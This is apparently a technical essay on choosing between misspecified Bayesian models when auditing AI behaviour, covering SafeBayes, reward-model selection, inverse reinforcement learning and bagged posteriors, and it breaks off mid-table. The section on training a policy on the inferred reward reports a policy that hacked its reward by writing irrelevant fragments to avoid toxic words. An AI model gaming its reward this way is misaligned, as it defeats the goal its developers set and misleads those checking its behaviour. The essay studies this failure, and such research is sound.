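In their simplest simulation, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. After heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1, and the outcome is noise around zero. After tails, the input and the outcome are both exactly zero. The true curve is therefore a flat line, and about half the points lie exactly on it. The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, which include the flat line. Their only flaw is the assumption that the noise has the same variance at every input.

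As data arrived, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. With 100 points, the Bayesian average over all the candidates overfitted badly, though less than ordinary least squares. The points at zero, which fit the true line perfectly, caused the overfitting. When Grünwald and van Ommen used only the 50 or so other points, the same method worked well.

Their main experiment replaces the polynomials with 50 independent features. In about half the observations, the features and the outcome are all zero. In the rest, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four features, plus noise with a variance of 0.05. Candidate $p$ uses the first $p$ features, so the best candidate has four, with an expected squared error of 0.025. In 30 repetitions, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions over the first 100 observations was about three times as large, or roughly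 0.075. Always predicting zero would have given 0.045.

The posterior settled on the four-feature candidate only after about 150 observations, and recovery took much longer with 100 features. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian inference did well with either number of features.

The failure is consistent with the theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues, which describes what happens to two given specifications as the amount of data grows without limit. In the 2017 journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that the predictions might never recover if the number of features is unlimited. They stress that their experiments do not prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

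### Why a blend can beat every line in it

The log evidence is the sum of the log scores of successive predictions, each averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible. When the candidate specifications are wrong, this averaged prediction can be closer to the truth than the prediction from any single parameter value.

A small example shows how this can happen while squared error gets worse. Suppose half the points have $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, and the other half have $x = 1$ and a $y$ that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The candidates are lines through the origin with constant noise. The best single line is flat and has a noise variance of 0.5. Compare it with a blend of lines that all have a noise variance of 0.1, and whose slopes are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and variance 1.15:

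| | Log risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single line | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Blend of lines | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Best line in the blend | 2.27 | 0.50 |

The blend has a much better log risk than the best single line, even though every line in it is much worse. At $x = 0$ the slope makes no difference, so all the lines give the same prediction and the blend's variance is only 0.1. At $x = 1$ the lines spread out and the variance rises to 1.25. The blend's variance therefore changes with $x$, which no single line's variance can do. Its gain at $x = 0$ outweighs the loss from centring its predictions on the wrong slope. The formula that links log risk to squared error holds only for specifications with constant noise, so it does not apply to the blend.

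More data would soon narrow the blend if there were only one slope to estimate. But with 50 features, 100 observations contain only about 50 informative points, so many combinations of weights remain plausible. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same pattern in the polynomial simulation, where the variance of the Bayesian prediction at zero after 50 observations was much smaller than the variance assumed by the best single candidate.

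Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run of the main experiment, the Bayesian predictions led the best single candidate by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been less than one in ten trillion. They still recommend standard Bayesian inference to anyone who wants only a good log score.

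Hypercompression cannot occur if every mixture of the candidates is also a candidate. A single refusal rate between 0 and 1 meets this condition, since averaging several rates gives another rate. Linear rewards with constant noise do not meet it. Bradley–Terry rewards also fail to meet it, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) includes a simulated example in which standard Bayesian logistic regression fails.

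### A learning rate below 1

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta)$$

A learning rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a learning rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate of 0.4, a log of 60 refusals in 100 prompts counts as 24 refusals in 40 prompts.

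The likelihood has to be raised to the power before averaging over the parameters. Raising the finished Bayes factor to the same power gives a different answer. In the refusal example, the evidence favours the fixed rate of 0.5 over the unknown rate by 1.1 to 1. Raising this ratio to the power of 0.4 gives 1.04 to 1, but raising the likelihoods to that power first gives 2.3 to 1. The lower learning rate weakens the data's support for a rate other than 0.5, so the ratio favours the simpler specification more strongly.

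The 2017 paper explains why this can work. For a small enough $\eta$, the adjusted posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior of a different, hypothetical model:

$$p^{(\eta)}(x, y \mid \theta) = p^*(x, y)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $p^*$ is the true process and $\theta^*$ is the parameter setting closest to it. At $\theta^*$ the fraction equals 1, so the hypothetical model contains the true process, and no blend can be closer to it. But learning is slower by a factor of roughly $1/\eta$.

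Nobody can calculate this hypothetical model without knowing the truth, so the auditor has to choose $\eta$ from the data. Choosing the value with the highest evidence does not work. It usually gives a value close to 1, because the evidence rewards the blend. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, instead minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\eta(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1})}\big[-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big]$$

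One version of SafeBayes scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, whereas the evidence averages the predictions before scoring them. In the example with lines, this worsens the blend's score from 0.65 to 5.77, while the best single line scores 1.07. A second version scores only the line with the average parameters, which gives 2.89. Neither version gives the blend a better score for imitating variable noise.

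In the main experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of about 0.4. Its squared error fell from the start, and it soon found the four-feature candidate. When the noise was constant, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference. In a related experiment that always used all 50 features, it did better than standard Bayesian inference even with constant noise, because the prior allowed for much larger weights than the true ones. A drawback is that the chosen rate depends on the order of the data, even when the order means nothing.

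A lower learning rate does not help with candidates A and B. Neither has parameters to average over, so a rate of 0.4 only reduces A's expected lead from 10.8 nats to 4.3. In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list other problems that a lower rate cannot fix, such as a prior that gives almost no weight to the best parameter values. If the auditor cares about a loss that the likelihood does not reflect, such as absolute error, they recommend replacing the log score.

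### Where cross-validation worked

Whether cross-validation solved the problem depended on what Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose and on how they scored the predictions:

| Choice | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Leave-one-out, using predicted means | Often kept too many features, even late in the experiment |
| Number of features | Ten-fold, using predicted means | Eventually found four, but predicted worse than SafeBayes below 150 observations |
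| Learning rate | Leave-one-out squared error | About as accurate as SafeBayes |
| Learning rate | Leave-one-out log score of the Bayesian prediction | Failed badly |

The log score failed because a blend can also have a good log score on held-out data. Holding data out prevents a specification from being scored on points it has already fitted, but does not prevent hypercompression. A held-out log score therefore cannot check the evidence here, but held-out squared error can.

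But squared error did not solve every problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen used cross-validation to choose the number of features and left the learning rate at 1, the squared error of the chosen candidates rose before it fell. AIC and BIC also did worse than SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations, though BIC eventually found the right candidate.

The supplementary material adds that leave-one-out validation also chose good learning rates when it used either of the two SafeBayes scores instead of the log score of the blend. It cites the 2014 report for this result, but that report only suggests trying the version with average parameters.

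### A hypothetical case with templated answers

Something similar could happen in an audit. Suppose a system answers half of all prompts with the same template, which always gets the same rating. It answers the other prompts freely, and the ratings of those answers vary widely. The auditor fits linear rewards with up to 50 text features and assumes equal noise for all answers. Only four of the features affect the ratings.

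The templated answers make the ratings look much less noisy than they are for free answers. The evidence could then favour a reward with dozens of features, and the auditor might conclude that the raters cared about all of them. Held-out squared error could show that this reward predicts poorly, but the auditor should calculate it separately for free answers. Nearly every candidate predicts the templated answers almost perfectly, so including them halves the measured gap between the candidates' errors.

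Some of Grünwald and van Ommen's variations suggest how closely an audit would have to resemble their design to have the same problem. Moving the easy points elsewhere on the true line made no difference, so the template's features would not have to be zero. The problem was smaller but remained when the easy points varied slightly, with variances 25 times smaller than those of the other points. It was much weaker when only a quarter of the points were easy. When the true weights were ten times as large, standard Bayesian inference predicted about as well as SafeBayes, and every method found the right number of features soon after 50 observations. The danger is therefore greatest when templated answers are common and the real effects are weak.

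A different prior might not protect the auditor. One published recommendation for regression priors worked well when half the points were easy, but the failure returned when three quarters were easy, with squared errors 20 times as large as before.

### How common the problem is

The strongest objection is that the design is contrived. Grünwald and van Ommen call it "evilly chosen" and admit that anyone who looked at the data would probably notice the problem. In 2014, they knew of only one test on real data, in which a related method did somewhat worse than standard Bayesian inference on most data sets. That test is weak evidence about SafeBayes, because the related method also did poorly in their own simulation.

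The problem also occurs outside simulations. The later paper *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* reports two real data sets on which two standard Bayesian regression methods fail, while a suitable learning rate gives substantially better results. Two data sets are too few to estimate how often this failure happens in practice.

A learning rate that improves predictions may not give trustworthy error bars. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four ways of setting the rate, including SafeBayes, judging them mainly by how often their intervals contained the best parameter value. A method designed to calibrate these intervals generally did best, but in some examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four. Jewson points out that a single learning rate generally cannot correct the uncertainty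 of every parameter at once.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the learning rate has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, once the posterior has concentrated, although it can matter in small ones. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's results, because the failures they report occur while the posterior is still spread out. How large the sample must be depends on the number of parameters. A log of 1,000 ratings is ample for a reward with four features, but a reward with 2,048 features would still have a widely spread posterior, so the proof offers little reassurance that the learning rate is unimportant in that case.

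## Choosing a reward model that a policy will be trained on

The marginal likelihood and held-out squared error both score a reward model on outputs that already exist, but training changes the outputs. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model therefore scores text unlike the text the developer tested it on.

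Even mild optimisation against a reward model favours responses whose scores are too high. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, a system writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose response quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average 1.25 better than a typical one, but its score is also 1.25 too high. The reward model's mean squared error is 1 on ordinary responses and 2.2 on responses selected this way.

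*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy generated the responses. Suppose judges prefer response A to B 60% of the time, prefer B to C 90% of the time, and are evenly split between A and C. No Bradley–Terry reward fits all three figures. If the policy writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, nearly all comparisons between different responses involve C. The best fit then predicts that B beats A 86% of the time. Training on this reward moves the policy from C to B, where the comparison between A and B matters most, and the reward ranks B above A although judges prefer A. Data from the original policy would hardly reveal the mistake, because only about one in 37 comparisons between different responses is between A and B.

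### Wrong assumptions about how rewards produce behaviour

To infer a reward from behaviour, an auditor needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in this assumption are harmless when the data are unlimited. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward also has to rank all other policies correctly, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value of $\beta$. If the auditor assumes that the agent always acts optimally, no error is harmless.

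None of the usual behavioural models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would do little. The paper uses the STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and close to 0.5 for almost any two rewards. If the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer to the true one than 0.5.

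For example, suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate stop, and we add 900 points to its reward for arriving at the stop and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel exactly. With a factor of 0.91, the route through the stop loses 10 points. An auditor who assumes 0.9 cannot tell from behaviour whether the inferred reward should include these changes. But if the agent's real factor is 0.91, they could alter which route is better. Scaling up both changes would make the distortion arbitrarily large, however close the two factors are.

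Small errors in the observed choices can also reverse the inferred reward. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.01, a judge should pick the better one in 50.25% of comparisons. A slight habit of favouring longer responses might lower this to 49.75%, and the inferred reward would then rank the worse response higher. A policy that maximised this reward would always give the worse response, even though the predicted probability is off by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, rules out such reversals. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can be large mainly in ways that have no effect on behaviour.

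These are worst-case results, and the examples behind them involve either huge bonuses that cancel or differences that hardly matter to the agent. A prior that favours small, simple rewards would make many of these examples improbable. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards for this reason, but the restriction helps only if the true reward is still in the set. The results about discounting and dynamics also apply mainly to agents that take many steps, since an agent that acts only once, such as a chatbot that gives a single answer, has no later rewards to discount.

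### A reward that predicts every choice and points the wrong way

The following example is adapted from one by Skalse and Abate. An agent moves around a grid whose edges wrap around, so that every square is alike. The ground is slippery. When the agent tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Its true reward depends on where it lands:

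| Movement | Straight | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| To the right | −1 | +2 |
| To the left | +1 | −2 |

Moving straight up or down earns nothing. Trying to move right therefore earns 1 point on average, trying to move left loses 1, and trying to move up or down earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses right 53% of the time, up and down 20% each, and left 7%.

The auditor records only the chosen directions and assumes that the agent never slips. The best-fitting reward is then +1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down, and it predicts the four probabilities exactly. Its expected squared error on new moves, summed over the four directions, is 0.63, the lowest possible, compared with 0.75 for uniform guessing. After 1,000 moves, the evidence favours the auditor's specification over uniform guessing by more than 200 nats, if every combination of the four probabilities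 was equally likely in advance. A correct specification that allowed for slipping would have the same expected error and the same evidence, given the same prior for the four probabilities.

A developer then trains a policy on the inferred reward in a simulator without slips. The policy always moves right and loses a point of true reward at every step. Always moving left would have gained a point per step, and moving at random would have averaged zero. A log of where the agent landed would have revealed the false assumption almost immediately, whereas more data on its choices would not have helped.

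### Options the agent never considered

An auditor also has to assume which options the agent was choosing from. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this need for a complete set of options as a limitation of learning from demonstrations. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper compared both packets, it infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

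Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best of the routes that person had thought of, and a robot inferred the reward from that route and its own list of alternatives. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one.

The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, but the worst type had a mean of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. There were 24 cases of each type, so the largest regret alone accounts for half of that mean. In the worst type, the robot's list included a best route that the person had never considered, and the person had considered some routes that were not on the robot's list. If the person chose the worst route on the robot's list, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

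Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few. That advice is tentative, because the robot in the peanut example already assumed too many. In the simulations, mean regret was 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything the person had considered plus a better route.

Bayesian evidence and held-out squared error respond differently to a mistake about which options an agent had. Suppose an AI agent uses tool A for 70 tasks and tool B for 30, and never uses tool C. One specification assumes that C was available and the agent disliked it, while the other assumes that C was unavailable. With uniform priors over the choice probabilities, the evidence favours "unavailable" by 51 to 1, while the expected squared errors on new tasks differ by less than 0.0002. But the evidence would still favour "unavailable" by 51 to 1 if the agent knew about C and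 always avoided it, because the log would be identical. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the agent had access to C. Otherwise, a policy trained on the first specification's reward might avoid C even if it is the best tool.

### What the judges respond to

Developers usually assume that people comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a measure they call regret. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

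The regret and total-reward specifications make different predictions, so data can distinguish them. On human preferences in a grid world, the held-out log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) was 0.57 per comparison for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gap of 0.05 between regret and total reward adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 comparisons. The regret specification also tended to produce policies that better matched what people wanted, so here the specification that predicted better was also the better one to train on. For complete responses to the same prompt, however, the two specifications make the same predictions, so comparisons between such responses can't distinguish them.

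Disagreement between judges is a harder problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward fitted to pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the chosen loss, so it is not a neutral summary of human preference. Suppose 80% of judges rate A above B by 0.5, and the other 20% rate B above A by 5. Together they choose A in 49.9% of comparisons, so the fitted rewards for A and B are almost equal, although the judges' mean reward favours B by 0.6. The fitted reward matches the pooled choice rate exactly and would do well on both criteria. Neither criterion addresses whether a policy should also take account of how strongly people feel.

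### What accuracy predicts

Most tests of reward models for language models report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the better response higher. The RewardBench 2 study by Malik and colleagues shows that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N sampling. They scored 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. Accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on those tests, so it accounts for about three quarters of their variation. Because the models ranged from poor to excellent, the correlation could be weaker among the top few.

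Benchmark accuracy was much less informative about how well a reward model would work in training. It could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60.

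Shared lineage between the policy and the reward model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same Llama base model, and they also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different collection of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They reported results for the best checkpoint from each training run, which could hide any damage from training for too long.

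### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the gap between accuracy and training results. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the scores of the policy's own outputs. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

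$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi$ is the starting policy, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $C$ does not depend on the variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

In their main experiment, another reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy (Pythia-2.8B) and responses from other models. They built a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale:

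| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

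The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

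These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. Accuracy on the policy's responses ranks the five trained models in the same order as variance does, so those five cannot show which of the two matters. The case for variance rests mainly on the proof and the squeezed reward.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several starting policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. High variance speeds up learning, but this model was inaccurate, so it did not produce the largest rise in true reward.

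For best-of-N sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only how it ranks the responses matters. This fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

A reward model also has to score new wording accurately as the policy changes. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of reward model trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the language model's internal representation of a response. An implicit one calculates it from how much the response's probability has changed since training began. The implicit type was usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. Training that raises its score for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged,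 or even lower it. On new subjects such as maths and code, the implicit type did as well as the explicit type or better. A single held-out score on responses like those in the training data would not show either of these differences.

### Accuracy, squared error and log score

Squared error and the log score would add something to accuracy, because they also depend on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose judges pick the better of two responses 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. Dividing or multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged:

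| Reward difference | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90% | 0.209 | 0.61 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.100 | 2.20 |

Squared error mainly penalises the underconfident reward, while log loss penalises the overconfident one far more. But if the developer rescales rewards to a standard size before training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues did, all three rewards produce the same policy. A large difference in log loss between two reward models may therefore be irrelevant to training. The auditor should rescale the rewards, or fit $\beta$ separately for each candidate, before comparing them. If the developer does not rescale, the size of the rewards matters because it determines how strongly training pushes the policy away from its starting point.

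Studies that compare these two scores with training results are much less prominent than studies of accuracy. Knox and colleagues report log loss along with policy results, and Bou and colleagues do the same with Brier scores.

### Training a policy on the inferred reward

In the last stage of their audit, Bou and colleagues used PPO to train the baseline model on the average reward from their posterior, and compared the result with training on the toxicity classifier. Training on the classifier reduced the rate of toxic continuations for a fixed set of high-risk prompts from 12–26%, depending on the model, to 2% or less for most models.

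The inferred reward passed the test only after more than one round of data. With the posterior from the first of five rounds, the policy learned to hack the reward, raising its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It avoided toxic words by writing fragments unrelated to the prompt, such as "Edit. And". With the posteriors from later rounds, its outputs were fluent and relevant. Its average reward and its distance from the starting model closely followed those of the policy trained on the classifier, and toxicity fell by a comparable amount.

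Held-out scores on pairs did not reveal this failure. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round had a pairwise accuracy of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.0525, while the reward from all five rounds, which was the better one, had 0.752 and 0.0528. These Brier scores are too low to be consistent with the accuracies, but neither measure favours the five-round reward. The Brier score on single texts did favour it, at 0.173 against 0.190 for the single-round reward. Single texts are a more relevant test because PPO scores each output separately.

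Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior. But each round also added new data and another 3,000 steps of fitting, and the policy was trained only on the posterior's average, not its width. The later rewards may have been better estimates. One could separate these explanations by fitting a single round to all the data for 15,000 steps and training a policy on the result.

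The test also depended on knowing the true reward. A real auditor could compare the retrained policy only with the system under investigation. If the two behaved similarly, the inferred reward would be good enough to reproduce the system in that setting, but the slippery grid shows that the same reward might still fail in another.

### Little use of the marginal likelihood

Published examples of choosing between reward models by their marginal likelihood are hard to find, though some may exist. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares models of human preference by likelihood, but uses each model's highest likelihood over a list of reward scales instead of averaging over a prior. Because each model has only one adjustable scale, averaging would probably lower all their likelihoods by about the same amount and change the comparison little. Averaging would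 matter far more for a neural reward model, but it would also be far harder to compute.

The main obstacle is that different policies learn best from different reward models, as Razin, Wang and colleagues found, so no single ranking can be right for all of them. For a given prior and set of comparisons, a reward model has the same marginal likelihood whatever policy the developer plans to train, and better estimates would not change this. Held-out error has the same limitation when the test responses come from a fixed benchmark, but unlike the marginal likelihood, it is easy to recalculate on fresh responses from the policy that will be trained, provided someone labels them.

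## Checks and remedies when every candidate is suspect

A specification can have the highest marginal likelihood of the candidates, the lowest held-out squared error or both, and still describe the system badly. Five checks catch most of the ways this can happen. The first needs only the existing log and the last needs new data, so it makes sense to run them in order of effort.

### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

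The first check is to score a trivial baseline, such as a coin toss for refusals or uniform guessing for an agent's moves. If no candidate clearly beats it, their ranking means little, as with the random moves on which guessing beat both goals and rules. Choi and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries almost no information, gives every possible outcome some probability and has a score that can be estimated precisely. For data on how fast a plankton species grows at ten temperatures, they also added a ceiling, a model with a separate mean for each temperature. An auditor with repeated samples can do the same by giving each prompt its own refusal rate and scoring those rates on further responses to the same prompts. If the loss per response is 0.69 nats for the coin toss, 0.60 for the best candidate and 0.45 for the ceiling, the best candidate achieves only 38% of the ceiling's improvement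 over the coin toss and misses most of the differences in refusal rate between prompts.

The next check is to simulate behaviour from each specification and compare it with the real log. In Larsen's log, 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across 20 runs. Under the fixed rule of 0.8, 99% of prompts would get a mixture of refusals and other responses in 20 runs. Under the adjustable account, 90% would before fitting. After fitting, even a prompt with 20 identical responses has a 49% chance of a mixture in its next 20, so the simulated share of mixed prompts is still about half or more. Both accounts fail the check because they produce far more mixed prompts than the log contains. A beta-binomial model with an average refusal rate of 0.8 and $d = 0.2$, which puts most prompts close to "always" or "never", gives 18%.

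The adjustable account came closer after fitting partly because it was fitted to the same log that its simulation was then compared with. Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2026), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, describe this as a general weakness of checks on fitted models and recommend simulating data that the fit did not use. The auditor should also compare a feature that fitting does not match automatically, because a single refusal rate fitted to a log will reproduce the log's average even if the account is wrong in other ways.

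The next check is to halve and double the width of each important prior. If the candidate with the highest evidence changes but the predictions hardly move, the choice depends on the prior, and the auditor should not name a winner unless the prior has a known source. If the predictions move too, the log is too short to fit the candidates. The log with 60 refusals in 100 prompts fails this check, but one with 70 refusals would pass. Jewson applies the same idea to the likelihood, for instance by varying the assumed noise, and suggests comparing predictions because different models often have no parameters in common.

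The fourth check is to resample the log and recalculate the winner. This means drawing prompts with replacement, each with all its samples, until the new log is as long as the old one. With 520 refusals in 1,000 responses, the claim of 0.6 beats the claim of 0.4 in 89% of resampled logs and loses in 10%, even though its odds on the original log are 11 million to 1. A winner that changes this often is not established. A stable winner can still be wrong, because resampling cannot add behaviour that the log never contained.

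Only a new kind of prompt can test for that. The auditor scores the fitted candidates, without refitting them, on prompts in another language, say, or on a longer task. *Bridging Models and Modalities* (2026), for example, reports that a model fitted to street data predicted other street data well but did much worse on laboratory data, while a model fitted to laboratory data predicted both about equally well. If the winner still scores best on the new prompts, the auditor has some reason to think it describes behaviour beyond the log. If the ranking reverses, the auditor should state which kind of prompt any claim about the winner applies to.

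### Averaging the posterior over resampled logs

The bagged posterior of Huggins and Miller turns the resampling check into a remedy:

1. Draw $M$ observations with replacement from the $N$ in the log.
2. Calculate each specification's posterior probability on the resampled log.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average the probabilities.

The size of the resampled logs controls how cautious the result is. For the log with 520 refusals, the probability of the claim of 0.6 against the claim of 0.4 is:

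| Method | Probability of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | above 0.9999999 |
| Bagged, $M = 1{,}000$ | 0.89 |
| Bagged, $M = N^{0.95} = 708$ | 0.85 |
| Bagged, $M = N^{0.75} = 178$ | 0.69 |

Huggins and Miller prove that if two fixed specifications are equally wrong and $M = N$, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in large data sets, so it is above 0.99 or below 0.01 in only 2% of them. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the bagged probability converges to one half, as it should when neither specification is better.

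Bagging also makes strong support for the worse of two specifications less common. Suppose the ordinary posterior would put almost all its weight on the worse one in about 1 data set in 50. Huggins and Miller report that the bagged posterior then gives it more than 90% in fewer than 7 data sets in 100,000. Their own formula gives about 1 in 2,000, which is still a large improvement.

On the whale data, the bagged results from different models of evolution typically overlapped by 30% to 50%, whereas many of the ordinary results did not overlap at all. Bagging could also have produced overlap by spreading the probability over very many trees, so Huggins and Miller checked for this. Every bagged posterior except the one from the amino acid model put substantial probability on the two trees that the most flexible DNA model favoured.

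They recommend $M = N^{0.95}$ by default, and $N^{0.75}$ when there is plenty of data and clear misspecification. To measure misspecification, they compare a parameter's ordinary posterior variance $v$ with its bagged variance $v^*$. With $M = N$, the bagged variance should be twice the ordinary one if the specification is right, so the index

$$1 - \frac{2v}{v^*}$$

should be close to zero. They treat 0.3 or more as a warning. An auditor who takes ten samples per prompt, with a correlation of 0.9, and models them as independent would get about 0.80 by resampling whole prompts.

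Bagging requires about 100 calculations of the evidence instead of one, although they can run in parallel. This is easy for refusal rates but impractical for a neural reward model. The theory covers only independent observations, so it does not yet apply to the successive actions of one agent. Bagging also does not reduce the influence of the prior, since a prior that is too wide lowers the evidence in every resampled log. When one candidate is true, the bagged posterior needs more data to concentrate on it.

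### Choosing the simplest candidate within a tolerance

Choi and colleagues avoid posterior probabilities of models altogether. They treat the log likelihoods as measurements of how far each candidate is from the truth:

1. Fit each specification $k$, and record its loss on every observation, $z_{ik} = -\ln p(y_i \mid \hat{\theta}_k) + d_k/(2n)$, where the last term corrects for fitting $d_k$ parameters to $n$ observations.
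2. Model the losses of all candidates jointly as multivariate normal, and draw about 1,000 plausible sets of true mean losses.
3. In each draw, keep the candidates whose mean loss is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the lowest, and choose the simplest of them.
4. Report how often each candidate was chosen.

The tolerance is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between a trivial baseline and the best candidate. A tolerance of 10% then means giving up at most a tenth of the best candidate's improvement over the baseline to get a simpler candidate.

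Suppose an auditor has three specifications of when a system refuses, and one response from the system to each of 1,000 prompts. Predicting a 50% chance of refusal on every prompt gives an average log loss of 0.693 nats.

| Specification | Parameters | Fitted loss | Corrected loss | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt length | 2 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 68% |
| B: topic | 8 | 0.506 | 0.510 | 95% |
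| C: topic and wording | 60 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 100% |

C leads B by 0.010 nats with a standard error of 0.008. A trails C by 0.061 with a standard error of 0.011, and trails B by 0.051 with a standard error of 0.0095. The shares of draws in which each candidate wins are then approximately:

| Tolerance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
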